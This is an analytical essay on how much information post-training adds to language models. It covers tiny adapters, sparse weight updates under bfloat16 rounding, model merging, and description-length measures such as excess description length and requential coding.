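The method of picking tokens can change a model's score by 23 percentage points. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) carried out 2,098 training runs on ten models, most of them with tiny adapters, and tested every model the same way. The base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.9% on GSM8K when each token was drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and 88.0% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

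Reinforcement learning with 256 trained parameters raised the model's sampled score by 15.6 points, to 80.5%, which is still below the untrained model's greedy score. Training up to 16 parameters barely changed the greedy score. On this test, the tiny adapters may have done little more than make the model's choices less random, which a user can do without training by lowering the sampling temperature.

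On MATH-500, reinforcement learning with an 81-million-parameter LoRA adapter raised the sampled score from 43.5% to 72.0%, well above the untrained model's greedy score of 64.0%. With a 16-parameter adapter, the greedy score rose by 3.7 points.

The two papers disagree most about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the headline result. Kulkarni and colleagues found that it gained only 2.9 points on MATH-500 even with ordinary LoRA, and they could not distinguish its gains with tiny adapters from noise. Morris and colleagues report a gain of 10 points on the same test with 13 numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, whereas Morris and colleagues allowed 3,072 in training, so the larger gain may depend on longer answers. It may also come from Morris and colleagues comparing their own scores with someone else's baseline. A rerun that tests the model the same way before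 and after training would settle this, and until then I would not put much weight on the exact figure of two thirds.

Model families other than Qwen respond much less. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, adapters of up to four parameters gained at most 1.9 points on base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Four parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 6.9 points.

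Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. This is plausible, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct much of MATH-500 from partial problems. If so, the size of the smallest sufficient adapter depends on how well pretraining has prepared the model for the task, and 208 bits is not a measure of the information in school mathematics.

### Random parameters and random changes

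TinyLoRA's trainable parameters move whole matrices along directions taken from the base model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) describes a cruder restriction, training only a small random subset of the model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

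At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, and 10,000 hold 160,000. Because the parameters are chosen at random, their positions carry no information about the task, and anyone with the seed can work them out. Donoway and colleagues found that the share of the gap recovered follows a logistic curve as the number of parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off. They report that this held across tasks, model sizes and model families, which seems at odds with the weak TinyLoRA results for Llama. "Up to half" describes the best cases, so the average could be much lower.

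*Bits That Count* reports a similar result using excess description length, a different measure of what a model learns. When a model already has the latent ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of its best performance.

One can also improve a model without training it in the usual sense. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made as many as 5,000 copies of a model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, scored the copies on a small set of problems and kept the best. A seed generates each copy's noise, so someone who has the base model and the list of seeds needs only the best copy's position in the list to recreate it. Picking one copy out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, or 12.3 bits for 5,000 copies, even though every weight in the model has changed.

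Gan and Isola define solution density as the share of random changes to a model's weights that raise a score by at least a given margin. If one change in a thousand gains 5 points, about 10 bits are enough to specify such a change. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, density rose steadily with size. Random changes barely improved networks without pretraining or very small models such as the 0.1-billion-weight GPT-2. Better pretrained models therefore need fewer bits to reach a given gain.

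The result is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the single best copy did much worse than the recommended method, in which the best 50 copies vote on each answer, and voting helps ordinary models too. Identifying 50 copies out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits. Training a single model on the 50 copies' answers kept most of the benefit. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K was 58.8% before training, 76.4% with voting and 74.9% for the single model.

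Gan and Isola also broke down the gains on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They found that 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but written up in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Much of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning also came from fixing the format. It is not surprising that a few hundred bits can teach a model where to put its answer, so the 12.3 points are more interesting, although some of them may come from voting.

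For some tasks, most random changes improved accuracy. Gan and Isola suggest this may partly explain why training with random rewards sometimes helps, since even a change in an arbitrary direction is likely to raise scores on such tasks.

### Why worked answers need larger adapters

With 13 trained numbers, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% on GSM8K and reinforcement learning reached 91%. With 120, they reached 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that generate images and video. Its adapters are steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers added to a model's internal signals whatever the input. On two kinds of reward, an image model gained about 4% more when reinforcement learning trained only these vectors than it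 did from ordinary reinforcement learning. The same kind of vector fell short in supervised fine-tuning.

This suggests that more bits do not always mean more learning. Morris and colleagues explain the result by how well each kind of training separates useful information from noise. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at 17 × 24 begin with "Let's see", and that the phrase has no effect on whether they are correct. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the phrase after correct attempts and lowers it after wrong ones, so over many attempts the changes cancel out. If attempts that split 24 into 20 and 4 are correct more often, the changes in favour of splitting add up. Supervised fine-tuning on a worked answer makes no such comparison, so if the answer begins with "Let's see", it pushes the model towards the phrase as strongly as towards the arithmetic. A large adapter has room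 for both, but a tiny one has to use much of its capacity on wording.

Another explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict text, while reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems. With 13 parameters, the setting that best predicts somebody's written solutions is probably not the one that solves the most problems. On this view, supervised fine-tuning can do worse even when the adapter isn't full, because its goal favors the wrong setting.

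In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the students received a score for every token. Distillation reached about 10% higher training rewards in mathematics than reinforcement learning applied directly to the same tiny adapter for the same number of steps, which suggests that token-by-token training does not in itself overload small adapters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger adapters, of rank 32, trained on only 100 problems to imitate a model that had been through reinforcement learning, matched its accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

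So supervised fine-tuning is not limited by the number of bits available. In both experiments, the teacher had started from the same base model and changed through reinforcement learning, so the student had little unfamiliar wording to learn. Both explanations are consistent with this. In Morris and colleagues' terms, the signal was already clean, and in terms of goals, the teacher's probabilities pointed towards solving problems. Zhu and colleagues add that using a teacher is also practical, because a large adapter can search for a good strategy more easily than a tiny one, even if the tiny one can store the strategy once it is found.

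Kulkarni and colleagues ran a sharper test by removing the policy gradient. Their program tries a setting of the adapter's adjustable parameters, measures the share of 256 problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting. It computes no updates for individual tokens, so there are no updates on irrelevant wording to cancel out. With up to four parameters, the search did as well as reinforcement learning or better. With four, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's sampled score on MATH-500 by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning. Both methods optimize the pass rate. The cancelling that Morris and colleagues describe may well happen in reinforcement learning, but a tiny adapter can improve the model without it.

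Kulkarni and colleagues ran the search once to maximise the sampled pass rate and once to maximise the greedy pass rate. With four dials, greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 3.2 points higher after the second search (standard error 1.3), averaged over the four general-purpose base models. If two versions of the pass rate lead to different settings, the goal of predicting someone else's text could easily lead even further from the settings that maximise it. This is the best support for the explanation in terms of goals, although the gains were small and varied a lot between runs.

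The length of the worked answers could also matter. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge needed for GSM8K, and that learning to write longer answers may account for much of the improvement. GSM8K's own solutions are only a few lines long, so fine-tuning on them teaches the model to write short answers, which would work against the improvement from reinforcement learning. If the model really scored 88.2% before fine-tuning under the same test conditions, then supervised fine-tuning with 13 or 120 trainable parameters made it worse, as one would expect if shorter answers lower accuracy.

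Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on the model's own correct attempts would help separate these possibilities. Those attempts have the model's usual length and wording, so most of the gap should close if unfamiliar text is the problem, but a good part of it should remain if the goal is the problem. Morris and colleagues trained on the dataset's answers, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs may give different results.

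## What does it show that ordinary weight updates compress so well?

Unlike the tiny adapters, which restricted training on purpose, ordinary reinforcement learning leaves every weight free to change. Yet most weights often end up with the same stored value they started with. Engineers use this to shrink the weight delta, the difference between a model's weights before and after training, to about a hundredth of the size of the full model. The size of these files depends heavily on how computers round numbers, so it is not a reliable measure of how much reinforcement learning adds to a model.

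### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models before and after each stage of post-training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights kept their value through reinforcement learning, compared with only 6% to 15% through supervised fine-tuning. The paper defines reinforcement learning broadly, to include direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers that the model need not have written.

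The training run that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero left 86% of the model's 671 billion weights unchanged. It changed the other 14%, about 94 billion weights. The rewards in that run carried at most 5.3 million bits, so at least roughly 18,000 weights changed for every bit of reward.

These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which misses real changes in very small weights. When they tightened the tolerance a thousandfold, the unchanged share fell from 96% to 72% for one model and from 81% to 52% for another. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits were identical. They found 36% to 92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights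 unchanged under this stricter test, but fewer than the looser tolerance suggests. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, the strict test gives 53.8% unchanged, whereas Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 77.4% in *Sparsity Curse* with the looser tolerance.

The share of weights left unchanged also falls as training goes on. Wu and colleagues followed models of one billion and four billion weights through training with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The unchanged share fell gradually, while accuracy went up and down. Mukherjee and colleagues saw it level off at around 80% in one run. The lowest shares in the Meta study, 38% and 36%, came from ProRL and its successor. ProRL trained a small model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles.

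Few weights change from one training step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on competition mathematics. Each run had 400 steps of 512 attempts. About 99% of the weights were bit-identical after each step, and no step changed more than about 2%. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that at least 98% of weights were unchanged per step in models of up to 671 billion weights.

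If each step changed 1% of the weights, chosen at random each time, 400 steps would change 98% of them. In most finished models the share is much smaller because the same weights change repeatedly. In a 30-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step about 72% of the positions that changed in a typical matrix had changed before.

### Why a small step leaves no trace

Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Around 0.01, the spacing is about 0.00006, so the nearest available values are 0.00995, 0.01001 and 0.01007.

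Reinforcement learning takes much smaller steps than that. Nearly all language-model training uses the optimizer Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. A weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate on most steps, whether its gradient is large or small. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight stored as 0.01001 has to move half the spacing, or 0.00003, before it rounds to a neighbouring value. That takes about 30 steps in the same direction.

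Small steps still add up because training programs usually keep a second copy of every weight in 32 bits, apply each step to that copy, and round it to bfloat16 before running the model. The 32-bit weight may change at every step, while the rounded weight in the model that writes the attempts stays the same for 30 steps and then changes slightly.

Because the spacing grows with the size of the weight, small weights change most easily. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that at their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is likely to change only weights smaller than about 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in their models are larger than that.

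Few weights change, even though Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of them received a non-zero gradient at each step. This finding contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues, who inferred from the unchanged values that training left about 70% of the weights untouched throughout a run.

### What the controls show

The clearest control is in *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu et al.), which counts the weights changed per step in four number formats for one reinforcement-learning run of a 30-billion-weight model.

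| Format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, ten bits for the digits) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 (16-bit, seven bits for the digits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same run, so the model learned the same thing in each, but the changed share varies by a factor of about 1,500.

The learning rate matters just as much. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, the share of unchanged weights started near 100%, fell to about 98% as the learning rate rose from zero to its maximum over the first 20 steps, and then settled at 99% to 99.5%. Rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so the rates that work for reinforcement learning are also low enough that most changes stay hidden. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Both groups cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity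 vanished when the whole run used 32-bit numbers.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. Over 300 steps of 0.000001 in one direction, a weight would move by 0.0003, five times the spacing between representable values near 0.01. If most weights moved that consistently, most of them would have changed. If the steps went up and down at random, the typical net movement would be only 0.000017 (0.000001 × √300), too little to change the rounded value. A largely unchanged model therefore suggests that the steps for most weights cancelled out, as one would expect when training follows noisy scores.

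This may also explain why the source of the training text mattered so much in Mukherjee and colleagues' own controls, where removing two common safeguards against large updates made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. On text that a model samples from itself, the corrections average exactly zero before any selection, whereas text from elsewhere keeps pushing the same weights in the same direction. In this respect, the number of changed weights does track how far the training text departs from what the model would have written. But the comparison includes public models from different groups, whose learning rates probably differed too, so it does not isolate the effect of the text's source.

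### Is there a subnetwork for the new skill?

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the changed weights as a small subnetwork that reinforcement learning selects. When they repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed positions were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues also found more overlap than expected by chance among five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. They argue that the pretrained model biases updates towards certain regions and that rounding only makes this bias visible.

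As a test, they rotated or reordered the weights in two layers without changing the model's behaviour. The overlap fell to chance in those layers but remained in the others. This shows that the positions depend on the pretrained weights, but the cause could be rounding rather than a deeper bias. A rotation also changes the size of each weight, and Zhu and colleagues found that updates land on small weights more often than chance. Two runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so rounding alone would make their changed positions overlap.

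Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated training with every weight outside the subnetwork frozen. The resulting model was at least as accurate as the original, scoring 72.2% on MATH-500 compared with 69.8%. But they chose the subnetwork by looking at the finished run, so the choice could carry information. Specifying an arbitrary fifth of seven billion weights takes about five billion bits, or 630 megabytes.

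The deltas also had nearly full rank, between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. Almost any scattered set of changed entries forms a matrix of nearly full rank, so random drift and rounding would produce the same result. The high rank is therefore compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning.

### What happens when two models are merged

Merging combines several models trained from the same base without further training, for example by averaging their weights. If reinforcement learning changed only a few weights for each skill, two runs should rarely change the same weights and merging should work well, but Wu and colleagues found the opposite.

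Averaging two seven-billion-weight models that different groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics produced a model that scored 82.4% on GSM8K and 63.0% on MATH. This was below the originals' average (89.1% and 76.3%) and below the base model's scores before either run (86.0% and 71.5%). Merging two models from supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from an average of 86.5% to 94.2% on GSM8K and from 58.5% to 71.9% on MATH.

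The contrast is less clear than it looks, because one of the two supervised models had dropped to 45.5% on MATH, far below the base model, so most of the gain on that test only recovered lost accuracy. With smaller supervised models, averaging lowered accuracy on MATH too, from 49.0% to 45.3%. Wu and colleagues then designed a merging method for reinforcement learning. Where two runs had moved a weight in opposite directions, it kept the change from the model whose output was more sensitive to that weight. The method recovered much of the loss, but its scores on the same pair, 86.6% and 70.8%, were still below the originals' average.

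Within each layer, the deltas of two reinforcement-learning runs were nearly orthogonal, so the runs moved the weights in unrelated directions. This is compatible with the overlap in positions, because two runs can change the same weight by different amounts or in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run finds its own shortcut to the same ability. Random drift would also make the deltas unrelated, but drift alone should not make the average of two good models worse than the base model, which gives their explanation some support.

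Whichever explanation is right, two weight deltas that barely resemble each other can both make the same model better at mathematics. Many of the bits in each delta must therefore describe the particular solution that run reached rather than what all solutions share.

### Sending only the changes

Weight deltas matter to engineers because large training runs often use one group of computers to run the model and generate attempts, and another to compute the updates. The new weights have to be sent between the groups every few steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run on widely scattered computers in which sending a 32-billion-weight model, 62 gigabytes in bfloat16, took an average of 14 minutes per round.

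The PULSE method sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The sender sorts the positions, stores the small gaps between them, and then applies a general-purpose compressor. The receiving computer overwrites those weights and gets a bit-for-bit copy of the updated model. In benchmarks on weight updates from 14 runs, this cut the data by a factor of about 79. In a live run over the public internet with a lower learning rate, the average update for a seven-billion-weight model was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, a factor of about 130. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose by 50 percentage points during the run.

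*SparseRL-Sync* works in much the same way, and Hu and colleagues give a formula for the saving. A bfloat16 value takes two bytes and a position takes four. If a share $\rho$ of the $N$ weights changed, the compression ratio is

$$\frac{2N}{\rho N\,(2+4)}=\frac{1}{3\rho}.$$

With 0.62% of the weights changed, the compression ratio is about 54. Storing the gaps between changed weights instead of their positions, and compressing the values, raises it to about 100. The formula depends only on the share of changed weights and the sizes of the stored numbers, not on the task, the rewards or the gain in accuracy.

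Miahi and Belilovsky adapted the idea to runs in which several computers train copies of the model and combine their updates every few steps. Each computer sends only the updates large enough to change a bfloat16 value and saves the rest for later rounds. For the seven-billion-weight model, this cut the data per round from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes, and final accuracy stayed within the variation between seeds for all four models tested. But early in training, some models learned more slowly until the saved updates had built up. So the updates that rounding hides contribute to learning, even though they don't appear when consecutive bfloat16 models are compared.

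### File size and information

If 1% of a model's seven billion weights change, specifying which ones takes about 0.081 bits per weight in the model, the entropy of an event with a probability of 1%. That comes to 566 million bits, or about 70 megabytes. Storing the gaps between neighbouring changed weights takes about the same space, because there are 70 million gaps and the average gap, 100, fits into one byte. The new values take additional space.

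Each of Miahi and Belilovsky's steps has 512 attempts, so its rewards hold at most 512 bits, or 64 bytes. Their reward also includes marks for format, but as with R1-Zero, these don't raise the limit. The list of positions is about a million times larger than the rewards. Over 400 steps, such lists would add up to 28 gigabytes, twice the size of the model, and the rewards to at most 26 kilobytes.

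The two numbers are compatible because they are description lengths for different receivers. Ben can rerun the step from his copies of everything else, so 64 bytes are enough to give him the same update as the 70-megabyte file. A computer that only generates attempts doesn't have the other computers' attempts or the optimizer's records, and it would have to repeat the whole training computation to use the shorter message. The larger file lets it skip that computation.

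Seventy megabytes is also more than the positions need, even for this second receiver. The calculation assumes that nobody can predict which weights will change, but small weights change more often and many positions recur. A better compressor could use these patterns to shrink the file without any change in what the model had learned.

If a receiver can rebuild the trained model from the base model, the decompression program and a compressed file of *F* bits, training added at most *F* bits of information to the weights. Unlike a limit based on counting rewards, this one covers every source of information, including web pages that an agent read during training, so it may be the only limit available for such an agent.

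The limit may be far above the real amount, though. Suppose someone shifts every weight of a seven-billion-weight model up or down by one bfloat16 spacing, using a random seed to choose each direction. A receiver without the seed needs one bit per weight, or 875 megabytes, to rebuild the result. That is eight times the size of the average update in the live run, but it contains nothing about mathematics or any other subject.

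An update file can be small next to the model and still have room for a lot of information. The average update in the live run is 108 megabytes, enough for about 160 compressed copies of *Middlemarch*. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that a seven-billion-weight model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, at 2 bits per weight, and that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The 108-megabyte file is about 6% of that capacity, so an update that leaves 99% of the weights unchanged can still have room for new knowledge.

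A file's size also doesn't limit how much better the model becomes. Morris and colleagues' 208-bit adapter recovered a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning, whereas the 875-megabyte file of random shifts would probably make the model slightly worse. PULSE and *SparseRL-Sync* have to reproduce every weight exactly, including changes that arose by chance in a particular run. Arguing from file size that a run taught the model little would require knowing the size of the smallest file that preserves the gain in ability. A compressed weight delta gives only an upper bound on that size.

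## Can counting bits tell elicitation from teaching?

The size of a compressed weight delta is only a loose upper bound on the information needed for a gain in ability. Two groups proposed more direct measures in early 2026. Donoway and colleagues count the bits of generalizable information that a model takes from its training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score.

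### Coding answers one at a time

Suppose Ana has five questions with their answers. Ben has the questions, the base model and the training code, but no answers. Ana encodes the first answer using the probabilities the base model assigns. The model gives this answer a probability of 1/16, so it takes 4 bits. Ben decodes it, and both train their copies of the model on it. The copies stay identical, and the updated model has learned something about this kind of question, so the second answer takes only 3 bits. The remaining answers take 2, 1 and 1. Ana has sent 11 bits, and Ben now has both the answers and the trained model.

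Statisticians call this scheme prequential coding, and Donoway and colleagues call its total length the MDL, for minimum description length. Part of the MDL goes on details that training could not have made predictable, such as which of two equally good phrasings an answer uses. To estimate that part, one finishes training the model, perhaps with more passes through the same examples, and measures its average loss on new questions from the same source. If that loss is 1 bit per answer, five new answers would still take 5 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is the rest of the MDL:

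$$\text{EDL}=\text{MDL}-n\cdot L_{\text{test}}=11-5\times 1=6\text{ bits},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final loss on new ones. Adding up how far each answer's cost lay above the final level gives the same result, 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0. Dividing by $n$ gives the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss.

The EDL depends on how the model learns as well as on what it learns. Suppose Ana and Ben use a lower learning rate, so that the five answers take 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 bits, and then make extra passes until the model reaches the same final loss. The EDL is now 11 bits instead of 6, though the model is no better. Training on all five answers in one batch would raise the EDL to 15 bits, because the untrained model would have to encode every answer at 4 bits. Donoway and colleagues defend this dependence on the grounds that some training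 procedures do extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise holding the procedure fixed when comparing tasks. But it means that an ability has an EDL only relative to a particular way of teaching it.

### Four toy models

Donoway and colleagues worked out the EDL for several idealised learners, including one trained on random answers. For 1,000 coin tosses, the MDL is about 1,000 bits, and the final loss on new tosses is still 1 bit each, so the EDL is about zero. This holds even if the model memorises the whole list and so has 1,000 bits about it in its weights, because EDL counts only the information that helps with new examples.

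In another toy example, a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions. Its average loss falls by only 0.05 bits, and the rule adds correspondingly little to the EDL. EDL can therefore be low even when the model has fully learned something rare. To look for a rare but dangerous ability, one would have to measure EDL only on questions about that ability.

The most informative toy model concerns tasks made of many separate facts. Take an invented language with 1,000 words, where each word could have any of 1,024 translations, so that learning one translation gives 10 bits. Each training example contains a random word. The model translates the words it has seen perfectly and has no idea about the others. With $K$ words and $\Delta$ bits per word, the expected EDL is

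$$\text{EDL}=\Delta K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right)-\Delta\, n\, e^{-n/K}.$$

The first term is the information in the words the model has seen, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode $n$ new examples with the trained model.

| Examples | Words learned | Bits in those words | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 950 | 47 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 6,320 | 2,640 | 2.6 |
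| 1,790 | 833 | 8,330 | 5,340 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The EDL per example rises until most of the words have appeared in training, then falls as further examples repeat words the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues take the rise as the sign of teaching. Suppose instead that a model already has the ability and only has to learn which task it is being given. Its loss might fall from 4 bits to 1 after a single example and stay there. The EDL is then 3 bits however many examples follow, so the EDL per example falls from the start (3, 1.5, 1 and so on). They take this immediate fall as the sign of elicitation.

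The table also shows that EDL can be far from the amount a model has learned. After 100 examples, the model knows 95 words, or 950 bits of unguessable vocabulary, but its EDL is 47 bits because it would still need about 9 bits for each new example. EDL per example rises here because the loss drops late, and falls in the other case because the loss drops early. So a low learning rate and a single pass through the data could make a latent ability look as if training had taught it.

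Format can distort the curve in the opposite direction. If every answer has to begin with "The answer is", the phrase takes many bits to encode the first time and almost none after a few examples. That early drop in loss looks like elicitation even if the model cannot do the task, and the EDL per example may rise only later, when the model starts to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

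### Can one yes-or-no label carry many bits?

Suppose a learner must choose among $m$ possible rules. A yes-or-no label can share at most 1 bit of mutual information with the correct rule, because it cannot share more than its own entropy. In one passage, Donoway and colleagues mistakenly argue that even a yes-or-no label can share up to log₂ $m$ bits. If that were true, it would undermine the limit on what rewards can teach.

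A single yes/no label can carry more than 1 bit when the answer is unlikely, as a rare success can in reinforcement learning, but the average is at most 1 bit per label. If only one of eight equally likely rules gives "yes" to a question, a "yes" provides 3 bits but occurs one time in eight, and the average over both answers is 0.54 bits.

The formal proposition behind the passage assumes that exactly one rule agrees with the label the learner sees, and that every possible label has the same number of rules behind it. Both can hold only if there are as many rules as labels, so with yes-or-no labels there are two rules and the label provides exactly 1 bit. The paper also gives a more general version without the second assumption, in which one example adds at most log₂ of the number of labels or log₂ of the number of rules, whichever is smaller. The eight rules are a counterexample to this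 version, which would limit the EDL to 1 bit. The rare "yes" takes 3 bits to encode and leaves nothing more to learn, so its EDL is 3 bits.

Donoway and colleagues are right, though, that a single bit can bring a large benefit. If a model can already translate into both French and German but has no information about which one a user wants, one bit is enough to specify the language, and the model then does better on every later question. The total benefit can grow without limit because the model reuses the same bit each time. This explains how very little training data can elicit an ability without any label carrying more information than its entropy.

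### Curves and thresholds in real models

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, looks for these signatures in real models. Donoway and colleagues used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. As the training set grew, the EDL per token fell steadily in tasks they classify as elicitation but rose at first in tasks they classify as teaching. When they shuffled the labels at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero, as the toy model predicts.

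They also divided the EDL by the number of trainable parameters. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once this ratio passed a threshold, which was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and 1 bit or more for teaching. An adapter therefore needs more parameters per bit for elicitation, but elicitation involves so few bits that the adapter can still be small. If eliciting an ability involved 100 bits, an adapter would need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 parameters to keep up with full fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training a similar number of randomly chosen parameters was enough for 95% of the gain.

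I doubt that the elicitation threshold measures capacity. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, find that adapters can store a couple of bits per trainable parameter. The teaching threshold is near that figure, so an adapter that falls behind full fine-tuning there is plausibly full. An adapter that falls behind at 0.05 bits per parameter has used perhaps a fortieth of its capacity. The cause must be something else, such as too few directions in which to change the model, or training that doesn't find the right parameter values. *Bits That Count* presents the thresholds as capacity limits that predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. They may well predict this for both elicitation and teaching, but for different reasons.

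The best evidence that the curves track elicitation comes from an experiment in which researchers took a task that had shown the teaching signature and taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the operator sign, before measuring the task again. The task then showed the elicitation signature, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. For most tasks, nobody can check independently whether an ability was latent, but here the earlier training had put the skill there.

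This shows that prior knowledge changes the curve, but not where elicitation ends. The fall by a factor of 10 to 100 suggests a sliding scale, on which a model that half knows multiplication would land somewhere in the middle. The target task needed fewer bits because the model had already received information about multiplication in earlier training, and a measurement that starts after that training cannot include this information.

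### Are these the bits in the weights?

Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as information the model has absorbed into its parameters, but the bits Ana sends encode only answers, not weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask when such a code limits the description length of the trained weights. They use the regret, which is the code's length minus the bits needed to encode the same training answers with the final model, whereas EDL subtracts the bits needed to encode new answers. They prove that if the final model fits its training answers almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights given the questions.

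For the memorised coin tosses, the regret is 1,000 bits and the EDL is zero. Both are correct, because the regret includes everything the model stored, while EDL includes only what carries over to new examples. But the theorem supports only the regret as a limit on what the weights contain.

The subtraction is not a lower limit on the necessary information either. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) discuss the version that subtracts the code length of the training data under the final model. They call it a non-rigorous estimate because nobody can decode a model from it, and they construct a much shorter code that does yield a model.

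In their scheme, Ana and Ben share a student model and a random seed, so both of their computers can generate the same numbered list of texts from the student. Ana also has a stronger teacher model. She picks a text from the list by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends Ben only its number. Both train the student on that text and repeat. This is the same trick as telling Ben that attempt number 734,912 was the one that passed. The message takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how much they disagree,

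$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

with $Q$ for the teacher and $P$ for the student. Where the models agree, Ana sends almost nothing, however unpredictable the text is.

Qiu and colleagues computed the length of this code for models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. Per token, it was between a tenth and a hundredth of the prequential code length, and the total was also well below the estimate by subtraction. Their student matches what the teacher learned but not its exact weights, and they trained every model from scratch, so the size of the reduction may differ for fine-tuning. The same logic still applies to fine-tuning. If a task has an EDL of 10,000 bits, the model absorbed that much under one particular way of training, and better-chosen training texts might have produced the same ability with far less. *Bits That Count*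 found that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, but that finding describes how the two kinds of task respond to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Rewards instead of answers

The theory of EDL covers only supervised training, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work. Reinforcement learning supplies no answers for Ana to encode, so the obvious extension is for her to encode the pass-or-fail scores, using the model's current pass rate as the prediction. Suppose training raises that rate from 10% to 50%. Each score then takes 1 bit to encode, up from 0.47 at the start, because the scores have become harder to predict. The EDL is therefore negative, even though the model has improved a great deal.

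Qiu and colleagues' code may get around this problem because it can take any model as the teacher, however that model was trained. Researchers could use the final model from a reinforcement-learning run as the teacher and its base model as the student. The length of the messages would then put an upper limit on the information needed to make the base model behave like the trained one. This would be more useful for the dispute than EDL because it would apply to the models that the claim about rewards concerns.

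### The superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues begin from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities. Its supporters point out that 1,000 examples can be enough, that training can achieve a lot by changing very few parameters, and that a well-written prompt sometimes works with no training. In each case, adding something short to the base model gets good performance from it.

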